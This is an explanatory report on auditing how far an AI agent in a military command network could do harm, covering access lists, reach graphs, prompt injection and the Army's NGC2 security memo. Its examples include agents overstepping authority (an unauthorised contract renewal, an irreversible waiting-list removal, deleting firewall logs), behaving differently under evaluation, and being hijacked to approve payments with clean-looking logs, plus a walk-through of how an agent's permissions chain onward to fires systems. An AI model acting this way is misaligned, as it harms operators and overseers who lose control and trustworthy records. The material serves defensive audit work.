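# Measuring the Blast Radius of an AI System in a Military Command Network

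## What blast radius means for an AI in a military command network

The blast radius of an AI system in a military command network is everything the system could damage or misdirect if it were mistaken, manipulated or misaligned (pursuing aims its operators did not intend). The term originally described explosions, and computer security engineers adopted it for the harm that can spread from one faulty program or stolen account. The same model has a much larger blast radius if it can send instructions to a dozen units than if it only summarises reports for a single desk.

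### Command and control, and the software that joins it up

*Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces". Command and control includes targeting, which means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each, and it depends on collecting and sharing information. US forces do much of this in large operations centers, where data arrive from many systems on many displays. Analysts copy what they need by hand into another system, a routine nicknamed "swivel chair" analysis.

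An integration layer is software that connects separate command systems so that data and instructions pass between them without people copying them across. For instance, planners at US Central Command used to gather information separately from operational and logistics planners, then combine it in documents and slide decks. After the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office connected two large data systems, a planner could immediately see where a proposed course of action would run into supply problems. An AI component inside such a layer can read data from both systems. If the layer also carries orders, the component may be able to send them.

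Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US Department of Defense's concept for connecting selected US forces across space, air, land, sea and cyberspace, both with each other and with allies. According to GAO, the concept is meant to guide many separate investments, the services and regional commands are still building their own systems, and the work of connecting those systems is far from complete. There is therefore no single "CJADC2 AI" whose permissions an auditor could look up, and the auditor needs to measure each AI component separately in the system where it runs.

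The concept does show what those components might eventually do. A requirements document of October 2024 lists 12 functions for systems under CJADC2, which range from reading information to giving advice and exercising command. They include tracking targets over time, generating courses of action and selecting the best, managing authorities such as rules of engagement, sending mission-type orders to subordinate commanders, and giving direction to allied forces.

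### Kinds of AI component

The simplest component is a model that answers questions. An officer asks what was reported about a bridge in the last week, and the model replies with text. The model may have very wide read access, but nothing in the world changes until a person acts on the answer.

A recommender ranks targets, proposes courses of action or flags shortages as a regular step in the staff's work. It still produces only advice, but the staff see that advice routinely, without having to ask a question first, and they may never consider an item it leaves off the list.

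The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agentic system as a language model combined with tools, outside data, memory and planning workflows. Such a system works without continuous human intervention, and some versions create sub-agents for parts of a job. Australia's cyber security agency wrote the publication with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A related publication from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes agents as carrying out actions over time towards a goal, whereas chat systems supply advice.

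The agent acts through a service account, which is an identity for software with its own permissions. To search a report archive, for example, the model calls the search tool, the tool presents the account's credentials, and the archive checks them and returns whatever the account is permitted to see. The same sequence applies if the tool submits a flight order. Ordinarily, the receiving system checks the credentials but not the model's reasons. This is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In a command network, the most important privilege is the tasking right, which is permission to send an instruction that a unit, sensor or weapon system will act on. Tasking rights range from drafting an order to releasing it.

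One model can fill all of these roles in the same headquarters on the same afternoon, because the labels describe how a model is connected, not how intelligent it is. The labels can also be misleading. If another system automatically acts on a recommender's top choice, the recommender has in practice become an agent, whatever it is called in the contract. The distinction has some official weight because, under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The same document opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in the defence sector.

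### From explosives to accounts

A bomb's blast radius is the distance within which the explosion does harm. Engineers who run large computing services borrowed the phrase to describe system failures. Amazon Web Services (2025) defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure or a faulty change, and limits it by dividing a service into cells so that a failure in one cell does not spread to the others. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, also counts how long a failure lasts, so quick recovery reduces the blast radius, as partitioning does. The usage dates back to at least 2018, when Amazon gave a talk, recommended by Tang, on minimizing the blast radius of failures.

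In security work, blast radius refers to the damage an intruder can cause. Microsoft advises organisations to give each user only the access the job requires, so that a thief who steals one account gets little with it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) defines blast radius as "the extent and reach of potential damage incurred by a breach" and calls for limiting it by segmenting access, reducing the attack surface and monitoring risks in real time. Zero trust is the policy of not trusting a user or device merely because it is already inside the network. The strategy's access rules cover people and "non-person entities", which would include an AI agent's service account.

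An AI component combines these senses of blast radius. It can fail like faulty software, an attacker can control it like a stolen account, and it can pursue the wrong goal without any attack. Its permissions are the same in each case. The comparison to a bomb is misleading in one respect, because the harm depends on what the component has rights over, not on what is nearby. Those rights may cover a unit on another continent but not a computer at the next desk.

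### Reachable surface, effective blast radius, maximum completed effect

"Blast radius" can mean several things, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, divides them in the most useful way so far. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after accounting for enforced security controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about by itself before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

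Suppose an agent in a brigade headquarters reads intelligence reports. When several of them point to the same place, the agent drafts a tasking for a surveillance drone to fly there at a set hour and look for specific vehicles. An officer must approve the draft before the drone unit gets it.

The reachable surface includes every report the account can open, probably far more than the few used for today's draft, as well as the queue where drafts wait and any address the agent can message. If the account has the right to submit orders directly to the drone unit, the surface includes that too, even if everyone intends the agent to use only the drafting function. OpenAI stresses that a tool connection is not permission to use every capability behind it. This is correct as a rule about authority, but reach has to be measured by what the receiving system would accept.

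The officer can refuse to sign a draft that looks wrong, but this control doesn't limit what the agent has already read. If the agent has copied a detail from a closely held report into a draft that a wider circle can see, the disclosure has happened even if the drone never flies. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts an outgoing message. The officer may also sign a draft that is wrong but looks right, so the drone spends the night over an empty valley while the vehicles take another road. That harm can happen even when the control works as designed, so it counts towards the effective blast radius.

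An effect that depends on someone else's independent decision does not count towards the agent's maximum completed effect. For an agent whose drafts need approval, the worst completed effect is therefore a disclosure or a false draft in the queue. This holds only if something other than the agent enforces the approval step. Discussing a database incident in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) observes that blast radius follows from an agent's effective capabilities and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. The drone agent's blast radius is thus quite different depending on whether approval is enforced outside the agent or only required by its prompt.

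| | The drone unit's system rejects any order without an officer's signature | Only the agent's written instructions require a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Reports, draft queue, message addresses | The same, plus the drone unit's order channel |
| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of reports; a bad flight that an officer approves | The same, plus a flight that no officer saw |
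| Maximum completed effect | Disclosure, or a false draft in the queue | The drone flies |

On an ordinary day the two arrangements would be indistinguishable. Drafts appear, the officer signs, drones take off.

Much depends on what counts as "independent", which OpenAI does not define. An officer who sees only the agent's own summary makes a decision that the agent has largely shaped. The guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For a drone tasking, the officer would surely also need the underlying reports and time to read them. OpenAI was also writing for companies that handle invoices and customer records, and it offers these ideas, which have no units or scale, as a quick way to compare deployments.

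### Reach, likelihood and skill

Blast radius measures how far the harm from an agent's failure could reach, not how likely the failure is. The Department of Defense splits risk into the probability of an undesired event and the severity of its consequences, and blast radius concerns the consequences. An agent with broad tasking rights has a large blast radius even if it is very reliable and its risk is perhaps modest. Frequent errors do not enlarge the small blast radius of an agent that can write only to its own scratch file. Even careful writing can confuse reach with likelihood. OpenAI describes effective blast radius in one place as harm that is still "possible" and in another as its "plausible" scope and severity. "Possible" is the better word for measurement because "plausible" brings in a guess about likelihood.

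Blast radius is also separate from skill, because some harms require almost none. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, so neither the agent nor the insider has to break into anything.

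Even an agent with narrow permissions might do great harm if it were good enough at finding flaws in the systems around it, so permissions and skill are not fully separate. In its account of a civilian agent that removed another customer from a waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities among the factors that make unsafe actions by agents more likely. The agent's user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A list of permissions therefore understates what a highly skilled agent could reach. It is still the right place to begin, because any estimate of what skill might add has to start from the permissions its account already has.

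### The case for measuring reach, and an objection

The main reason to measure blast radius in the command layer before other places where militaries use AI is that an AI in one position there may affect many units. A faulty AI on one drone endangers that drone and whatever is near it, while the same fault in software that assigns drones could misdirect all of them. US Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, a prototype when GAO described it, is meant to let decision-makers plan and execute fires (attacks with artillery, missiles and the like) across services and partner forces. What an AI component could do inside such a system would depend on its account's permissions, which nobody could determine by examining the model.

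Reach is also easier to establish than reliability. Estimates of how often an agent will misbehave come largely from tests, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during evaluation. Auditors can assess reach by reading the service account's permissions, which do not depend on how the agent behaves under test, though the audit may be slow and the records messy.

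An objection that soldiers may find obvious is that being able to send an order doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. A battalion commander who receives an absurd instruction can telephone headquarters, and a gun crew can ask for confirmation. An account that can send orders to forty units can control them only as long as the people in them believe the orders and carry them out. A figure that doesn't account for those people will overstate what the AI could bring about.

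The objection that subordinates can refuse orders is sound, and maximum completed effect accounts for it by ending the count at anyone who can refuse, since that person makes another independent decision. How much this reduces the total depends on the link. People refuse orders that look wrong, but orders from a hijacked agent may look entirely right. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a trusted agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and leaves audit logs that appear legitimate. People also need time to decide whether to refuse. A targeting team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and officials told GAO that advanced AI tools might raise this to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds around the clock for the whole team. Some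 recipients do not evaluate orders at all, such as a sensor that accepts any valid instruction from a valid account.

Much of the harm can also occur without the AI giving an order. If a false track enters the picture that several headquarters share, their commanders may issue orders that are lawful and given in good faith but wrong, and their subordinates will have no reason to refuse them.

The measurement should therefore count human refusal as a control at each link where the person has the information, time and technical means to stop the action. Determining how often soldiers would question an order drafted by software requires empirical evidence.

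No military appears to have published a blast radius measurement for an AI system in service. The Pentagon's definition, the six agencies' advice on privileges and OpenAI's questions for companies don't include one. A classified estimate may exist; GAO notes that the main planning documents for CJADC2 contain classified elements. An outsider has to estimate the blast radius using methods from computer security and whatever audits, officials and journalists disclose about the networks.

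## Choosing what to measure and listing the AI's access

Before measuring an AI's blast radius, an auditor has to record which component they are measuring, which networks it runs on, which identities it uses, and the date. A mistake in any of these entries can completely change the result.

The auditor has to name the unit and the layers it has, as well as the model, because two units with the same command system can have different parts of it. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers in the US Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2): the applications soldiers use, a data layer that feeds them, the servers and cloud services underneath, and the radios and satellite links that carry the traffic. III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving the servers and links first and will get the data layer and applications later, according to DefenseScoop's *III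 Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The Army planned to give the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado all four layers for its tests. An AI that works through the data layer could therefore reach a great deal in Colorado and nothing in Texas.

The date on the access list matters because software updates can change the AI's access. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write after an update. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes how NGC2's developers continuously ship updates and security patches, so an undated access list could be wrong within weeks.

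The network entry should include the classification level and whether the link to higher headquarters was up. In an exercise in early 2026, simulated jamming cut a cavalry squadron off from its division's cloud. The squadron's commander told Defense One (2026) that it could still track the battle internally and that data flowed in both directions again once the jamming stopped. An AI on the squadron's own computers would have lost most of its reach for the hours the jamming lasted, then recovered it. The auditor should measure the AI's reach with the link up, when it is larger, and note the disconnected state.

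The hardest entry to fill in can be the identity each AI component acts under. Some components have their own service account, while others borrow the permissions of whoever is using them, so they can open archives for a general that they can't open for a clerk. For a component that borrows permissions, the auditor should list what it could reach on behalf of its most privileged user. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from any person's. If an agent and three watch officers share a login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them sent a message.

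### Mistaken, manipulated or misaligned

The auditor next decides what kind of failure to assume, because this determines which rights and connections count. The example is again the brigade agent that reads intelligence reports and drafts drone taskings.

A mistaken agent makes an error while using the rights and tools it was given. It might misread a grid reference and draft a flight to the wrong valley. The auditor counts everything those tools allow, which is often more than the assigned task requires. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its payment limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

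A manipulated agent follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The auditor now needs to know who can write to each source the agent reads. A report archive open to a dozen partner units gives an attacker many more ways to plant instructions than one that only the brigade's own analysts can edit. Combinations of access rights also matter more, because an honest error usually spoils one action at a time, whereas an attacker can have the agent open a closely held report and then send its contents to an outside address. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations for this reason.

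The Army tests models for this weakness with a tool called ARGUS. It runs more than 1,000 automated tests for prompt injection and other faults, and can block malicious prompts, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026). The results help estimate how easily an attacker could steer a model, but not what the attacker could reach afterwards.

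A misaligned agent may look for any usable path, including ones its operators did not intend. The auditor therefore also lists rights that the agent's account holds but no ordinary tool uses, passwords the agent's software could find on its server, known flaws in neighbouring applications, and indirect paths through other systems.

The skill an AI is assumed to have at breaking into systems has no obvious limit. If it is assumed to be able to break into everything, every deployment gets the same score. A workable rule is to count only paths for which there is some evidence, such as a readable password, a recorded flaw that has not been repaired, or an interface that accepts commands without checking who sent them. This rule misses undiscovered flaws, so the result is a minimum estimate of a misaligned agent's blast radius.

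The auditor should report the three results separately. If the auditor can measure only one, manipulation is probably the best choice for any component that reads text from outside its own headquarters. That result covers most of what a mistaken agent could do and doesn't require guessing how good the model is at finding flaws.

### The access list

The access list has one row for each system the component can use. A short list for the fictional brigade agent might look like this:

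| System | Network | Identity used | Right held | Approval required | Evidence that the right works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence report archive | Secret | Agent's service account | Read every report in the division | None | Hundreds of reads logged this week |
| Weather feed | Unclassified, copied one way to secret | None | Read | None | A new forecast arrives each hour |
| Draft queue | Secret | Agent's service account | Create and edit drafts | None | Drafts logged daily |
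| Staff messaging | Secret | Login shared with watch officers | Send to any address on the network | None | Messages arrive, but the log cannot separate agent from officers |
| Drone unit's order system | Secret | Agent's service account | Submit orders | Officer's signature, checked by the drone unit's system | In a test, the system refused an unsigned order and accepted a signed one |
| Supply database | Secret | Password in a file on the agent's server | Change stock requests | Unknown | Nobody has tried |

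The supply database counts toward the blast radius only if the auditor assumes the agent is misaligned, because none of the agent's ordinary tools uses the database's password. The weather feed poses little risk if the agent is merely mistaken, but an attacker who could edit the forecasts might use them to plant instructions. Messaging access is much more serious when combined with access to the report archive.

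In the approval column, the auditor should record what enforces the approval and leave unknown entries marked "unknown". The auditor gets an upper estimate by treating each unknown approval as no approval, and a lower estimate by leaving those rows out. The gap between the two estimates is a fair measure of the uncertainty about the deployment.

The evidence column distinguishes working connections, which have been shown to carry data or instructions in ordinary use, from advertised connections, which may exist only in program documents or speeches. The best evidence is recent ordinary use, followed by a test, then a permission record, then a diagram. A test in which the receiving system refuses a command is also worth recording, because it is evidence that a control works.

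### Where the entries come from

The auditor usually starts with the system's security authorization papers. These cover its design, connections and known weaknesses, and an official reviews them before the system joins a military network to decide whether to accept the risk. They show what the designers meant to connect, but they describe the system on the day of the decision and leave out anything engineers added later.

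An interface registry is a catalogue of the services that software can call and the data each one offers. The company Raft supplies such registries for NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). An auditor can use a registry to find possible destinations, but it may not show which accounts can use them, and it omits any link that engineers didn't register. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Application and Workload Pillar*, suggests using vendors, documents and discovery software to compile an inventory of applications, and also inspecting network traffic. Traffic inspection can expose an unregistered link, but only if something uses the link during the inspection.

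Errors in an inventory can spread to access rules. NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar* tells organisations to use their data catalogs and device and application inventories when writing those rules. An application missing from the inventory may therefore have no rule.

Identity records hold accounts and their permissions, so they come closest to answering the auditor's question. They omit shared passwords and any account that exists only inside a particular radio or weapon. They are also likely to be less complete outside ordinary office and server systems. A presentation by Resnick (2025) of the Pentagon's zero trust office gives fiscal year 2027 as the date for basic zero trust controls on unclassified and secret information technology, and a notional date of 2030 for operational technology, which controls physical equipment.

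Logs can show that an account used a right, when it did so and with what result. OpenAI's minimum log for an agent includes the person who started the task, the agent's identity, the action and its destination, the approvals, and the effect. But an unused right leaves no trace, and the brigade agent's most dangerous rights may well be the ones it seldom uses. If it has never submitted an order, the auditor can't tell from a year of perfect logs whether it could.

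Discrepancies between these sources are often the most useful finding. If the identity records include a right that is not in the authorization papers, somebody added it later or granted it by accident. If traffic goes to a destination missing from the registry, the auditor has found an unregistered link and should ask who built it.

### What counts as one system

The number of rows depends on what the auditor counts as a system. NGC2 can count as one platform or as four layers. Axios reports more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and GAO also reports up to 23 kinds of hardware. An auditor could accurately say that an AI with access to all of NGC2 reaches one system or several dozen.

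Data feeds make the count even less certain. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a Mr. Keane, who says NGC2's builders learned that the data sit "in many different places" rather than in one system they could connect to. One map on a commander's screen might combine thirty feeds, so an auditor could count the AI's access to that map as one source or as thirty.

The number of systems listed can fall even as the AI's reach grows. The 4th Infantry Division's gunners have been using a program called the Artillery Execution Suite. In *4ID Forges the Future of War* (Jackson, 2026), a fire control officer said the next exercise would test a version fully integrated into NGC2's application and data layers. An auditor who had listed the artillery program and NGC2 as two systems might then list only one, although an AI with broad rights in NGC2 may be closer to the howitzers than before.

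A reasonable unit for the access list is any system that decides for itself whether to accept a request, because each such system is a place where someone could block the AI or revoke its access. A platform that checks users only at login counts as one unit, and the auditor must then describe everything that login gives access to.

Even with a consistent unit, the auditor should not add unlike things together, for example by counting a weather feed, a planning application and a rocket launcher as three systems. The report should give separate totals for data sources the AI can read, applications it can change, and units, sensors or weapons it can task. Two estimates of the same headquarters are comparable only if their definitions match.

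### The NGC2 memo of September 2025

The early NGC2 prototype is the best public example of a network on which nobody could have made a reliable access list. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, led the work with partners including the data analytics company Palantir. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". Breaking Defense reported the memo first. Reuters then saw a copy, and BNN Bloomberg carried its account as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

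Chiulli complained that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. He also complained that the system kept no log of what users did, and that the platform hosted third-party applications whose security the Army had not assessed. One of these applications had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. He concluded that an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes him on an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

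An auditor who had tried to list an AI's access on that prototype would have had to write "everything" in every row of the rights column. That is an upper limit, but a vague one, because the auditor couldn't turn it into a list without knowing which applications were present, and new ones were being added without proper review. It also leaves tasking rights unclear, because the published accounts show that users could open every application, but not that any user could send a fire mission from one.

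The missing logs would have left the evidence column almost empty. An auditor could have tried each right, but could not have found out which rights an account had already used, or whether someone else had used them in its name. The unassessed applications would have most weakened an estimate for a misaligned agent, because each might have contained flaws or stored passwords that opened further paths, and the Army had not yet checked them. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) had already called for continuous monitoring of user activity to govern access and privileges.

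Chiulli's findings, as the press reported them, concern users and hosted software, not AI agents in particular. If the platform couldn't restrict anyone's access, it is fairly safe to infer that an agent's service account would also have had unrestricted access.

### The replies, and what later tests found

The Army did not dispute the findings. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped sort and mitigate vulnerabilities. Anduril told Reuters that the concerns had already been addressed in normal development and that the report was "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson said no vulnerabilities were found in the company's platform.

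Anduril's reply is plausible, since the prototype was only months old and early reviews are meant to find such faults. But neither company published evidence that would let an outsider check its statement. Palantir's statement could be entirely true and the main problem could still remain, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, and a platform can let everyone see everything without a coding error. The headline on Collins's article describes the Army as "immediately" resolving the risks, a stronger claim than Garciga's statement about putting "mitigations in place".

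Some of the work was evidently unfinished that autumn. At an Army association meeting, apparently in October 2025, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" (GovCIO Media, *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*). This kind of control grants access according to facts about the user and labels on the data, and it would have addressed Chiulli's first complaint. Rey was speaking of the Army's data generally, so his question does not prove that NGC2 still lacked such controls.

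The exercises that followed mostly tested other things. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in one of them, but these were goals for the whole exercise, not a security score. The Army's test command evaluated another event in January and February 2026 and found progress in all four layers. According to GAO, the command's evaluators left the review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

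Security had a much larger place in Ivy Mass, a division-wide exercise in spring 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) counted 11 cyber red team units, which play the enemy and probe for weaknesses ranging from gaps in the network to Wi-Fi passwords. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* gives the purpose as finding and correcting vulnerabilities, a term that covered many kinds of weakness. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes one team's assessments, which used an emulator to reproduce the effects of electronic warfare on communications. Those assessments are valuable for studying jamming but provide very little evidence of whether a supply clerk can open an intelligence file.

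After a larger exercise in July, the Army declared NGC2 ready for use across the force. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). In their most direct answer yet to the memo's complaint about unassessed software, officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined it.

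The quarantine suggests that the Army can now see at least some of what its applications are doing, which is an improvement on the situation Chiulli described. But these are officials' accounts of their own program, and they cover the software more than the users. No published account includes a retest of whether an ordinary user can still open everything, or whether the system now records what that user does. An auditor working from public sources in October 2026 could reasonably mark application review as "reported by officials" but would have to mark access control and user logging as "unknown".

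Somebody with access to the network could settle both questions in an afternoon by logging in with a low-privilege account, trying to open an application the account should not be able to use, and checking whether the attempt appears in the log. Repeating the test with an AI's service account would provide the first reliable row of the AI's access list.

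## Counting the systems the AI can reach

The access list covers only the systems that an AI can use directly. If one of those systems can change others, the AI may be able to reach much further through it. To find these indirect routes, the auditor turns the list into an access graph, where points represent accounts and systems and arrows represent the usable rights between them.

### Points and arrows

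Every arrow needs a type, because rights differ in what they allow the AI to do next.

| Arrow from A to B | Meaning | Can the AI go on from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Network route | A's computer can open a connection to B | Not without a permission |
| Read | A can see the data in B | Usually not, unless the data include a password or key |
| Write | A can add or change data in B | Yes, if B acts on the data or passes them on |
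| Administer | A can change B's programs, settings or accounts | Yes |
| Act on behalf of | A can sign in as B | Yes, with all of B's rights |

Arrows point in the direction that control spreads. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025), from SpecterOps, which makes the access-mapping tool BloodHound, explains this rule with group membership. A user who joins a group gains the group's permissions, so the arrow runs from the user to the group. An arrow from the group to the user would show a path that doesn't exist, because the group gains no control over the user.

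An arrow for a data feed has to point the way the data moves. If a fires system reads from a database, a false entry travels from the database to the fires system. The read permission belongs to the fires system, so an auditor who copies arrows straight from permission records will draw this one backwards. The count will then stop at the database and miss the fires system and the guns it controls.

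SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* gives BloodHound's rule for the table's last column. The search follows an arrow only if whoever controls the start can gain enough control of the end to use its rights. Help desk staff who can reset Bob's password can log in as Bob, so the search continues through Bob's account. Some rights give this control only in combination. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, an account with two particular copying permissions can copy the password data for a whole domain, but neither permission gives control by itself. BloodHound adds one arrow for the pair before it searches.

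A single credential can produce hundreds of "act on behalf of" arrows. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a commercial identity service, groups AI agents under a template called a blueprint. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each customer's directory, and its credential signs in all of them. Anyone who obtains the credential gets every permission that any of those agents holds. The agents can also inherit permissions that don't appear on their own records, so an auditor who looks up only one agent's identity may miss some arrows.

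### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is a standard method for finding every point reachable from a starting point by following arrows. It finds the points one arrow away first, then those two arrows away, and so on.

1. Mark the AI's account as found and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first point out of the queue and look at each arrow that leaves it.
3. Whenever an arrow leads to an unmarked point, mark that point, note which arrow led there, and add the point to the end of the queue.
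4. Return to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

The AI's reach is the number of marked systems. The auditor can use the notes from step 3 to retrace the chain to any of them, which is useful when a system's owner says the AI can't reach it.

The search adds each point to the queue at most once and examines each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the total number of points and arrows. Searching a headquarters network with 10,000 points and 200,000 arrows would take about 210,000 small steps, a fraction of a second on a laptop. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the time for repeating the search from each of *n* agents as O(*n*(*n* + |*E*|)), where |*E*| is the number of arrows and O means "grows no faster than". That is still manageable for thousands of agents, so nearly all the work of an audit is finding out which arrows exist.

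An AI's account might have only one permission, to write workflows to a server that runs them automatically. The server administers a target database and a supply database. A fires system reads the target database every few minutes and shows new entries to gunners.

| Point taken from the queue | Points newly found | Queue afterwards | Systems reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's account | Workflow server | Workflow server | 1 |
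| Workflow server | Target database, supply database | Target database, supply database | 3 |
| Target database | Fires system | Supply database, fires system | 4 |
| Supply database | None | Fires system | 4 |
| Fires system | None | Empty | 4 |

The AI can reach one system directly and four through chains. Its access list would show only the system it reaches directly, a server that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

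The count is four if the server runs workflows with its own administrator rights, because the AI can use those rights by writing a suitable workflow. If the server uses only the permissions of whoever wrote the workflow, the AI gains no new access and its reach stays at one. The auditor can find out which applies by having the AI's account submit a harmless workflow that tries to change a dummy record in a database.

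The fires system also belongs in a different category from the databases, because the AI could rewrite either database but can only feed the fires system false targets. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* has separate rules for the spread of rights and the spread of information. One of the information rules, "post", fits this case closely, since it covers one program writing to a passive store that another program reads. The clearest report would therefore say that the AI can control three systems and can feed false information to a fourth.

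### Routes and permissions

An AI can use a system only if it has both a route to that system and permission to make requests there. The auditor should therefore draw an arrow that the search can follow only where both exist.

Each arrow needs a route from the computer where that arrow starts, which may not be the computer running the AI. In the example, a firewall might block the AI's computer from both databases. An auditor who tested the connection from there would rule out the databases and the fires system and report a reach of one. That count would be too low, because the workflow server makes the connection, and the firewall has to let the server through for ordinary work to continue.

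If a route has no permission but the receiving program has a known, unpatched flaw, the auditor still adds an arrow for the flaw. The auditor labels it separately so that anyone who disagrees with including it can remove it and rerun the search.

Approving systems one at a time can miss what an intruder could do by breaking into several of them. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) examines a version of this problem. Suppose one computer is secure enough to keep top secret data from people with secret clearance, and its neighbour is secure enough to keep secret data from people with no clearance. An intruder who defeats both in turn can move top secret data to someone with no clearance, although neither computer was approved to guard against so large a gap. The paper gives a method for finding such chains. For a fixed set of classification levels, its running time grows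 in proportion to the number of computers and links, while the running time of the best earlier method grew with the cube of the number of computers.

### Attack graphs and BloodHound

Attack graphs apply the same idea to break-ins. Parisel cites two methods from 2002, one by Ammann and colleagues and the other by Sheyner and colleagues, and notes that each arrow in such models has explicit preconditions. For example, an intruder may be able to take over a database if the intruder can already run programs on a certain server, that server can connect to the database, and the database has a particular flaw.

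Steps with several preconditions require a small change to the search. The program goes through the list of possible steps, takes every step whose preconditions all hold, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing new. If an order needs approval from two officers' accounts, for example, the program counts the AI as able to approve it alone only if the AI can sign in to both.

BloodHound searches for chains of identity rights, mainly in Microsoft's account systems, and produces two figures close to what an auditor of a military AI would want. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines "impact" as a measure of "potential blast radius", expressed as the number or percentage of accounts and computers that someone could compromise through a given weakness. "Exposure" reverses the search, starting from a valuable system and counting who can reach it. A commander might find exposure more useful,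 since it could show how many accounts, human or AI, have some chain to the rocket launchers.

Neither figure can be used unchanged for a command network. The arrow types that SpecterOps publishes for Microsoft systems are identity relationships, such as group membership and administrator rights, so the auditor must also check the network routes. BloodHound's impact count covers only things that can sign in and hold permissions, so it might leave out a data feed or a howitzer, however much depends on it. The tool accepts other kinds of system through an extension, OpenGraph, but users have to design the points and arrows themselves. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory* warns that contributors often draw isolated pairs of points that never form a longer chain, which would make every reach count one.

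### When rights can spread

The search so far treats the arrows as fixed, but some rights let their holder grant more rights. An AI that administers the server where a headquarters keeps its user accounts could give itself access to almost anything, and the graph would then be out of date.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can work out in advance where access rights will end up. They described a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. A right "leaks" when a command puts it into a cell that did not contain it before. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given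 table, can leak a given right.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) represents a computer system as a table of the rights each user or program holds, with a set of commands that can change the table. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the table that did not already contain it. The paper proved that whether a given right can leak is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every system. The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which works by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, the symbols become rights, and the commands carry out the machine's moves. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict for every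 machine whether it will reach that state, so no procedure can predict every leak.

Real computers have limited storage, so the question can be answered in principle, but not necessarily in practice. Harrison and colleagues showed that even if nobody can create new users or files, the problem belongs to a class that probably requires exponential time, so the work may multiply with each addition to the system.

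The take-grant model gives a much better answer because it allows only a few fixed rules. If an agent has the "take" right over an officer's account, it can take any right that account holds. If it has the "grant" right over another account, it can pass its own rights to that account. The remaining rules let it create new points in the graph and give up rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a program can decide whether a right can spread from one point to another in time proportional to the size of the graph.

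Bishop explains that when two active parties in the model cooperate, rights can move in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. Two cooperating agents connected by one such arrow can therefore each obtain every right the other has.

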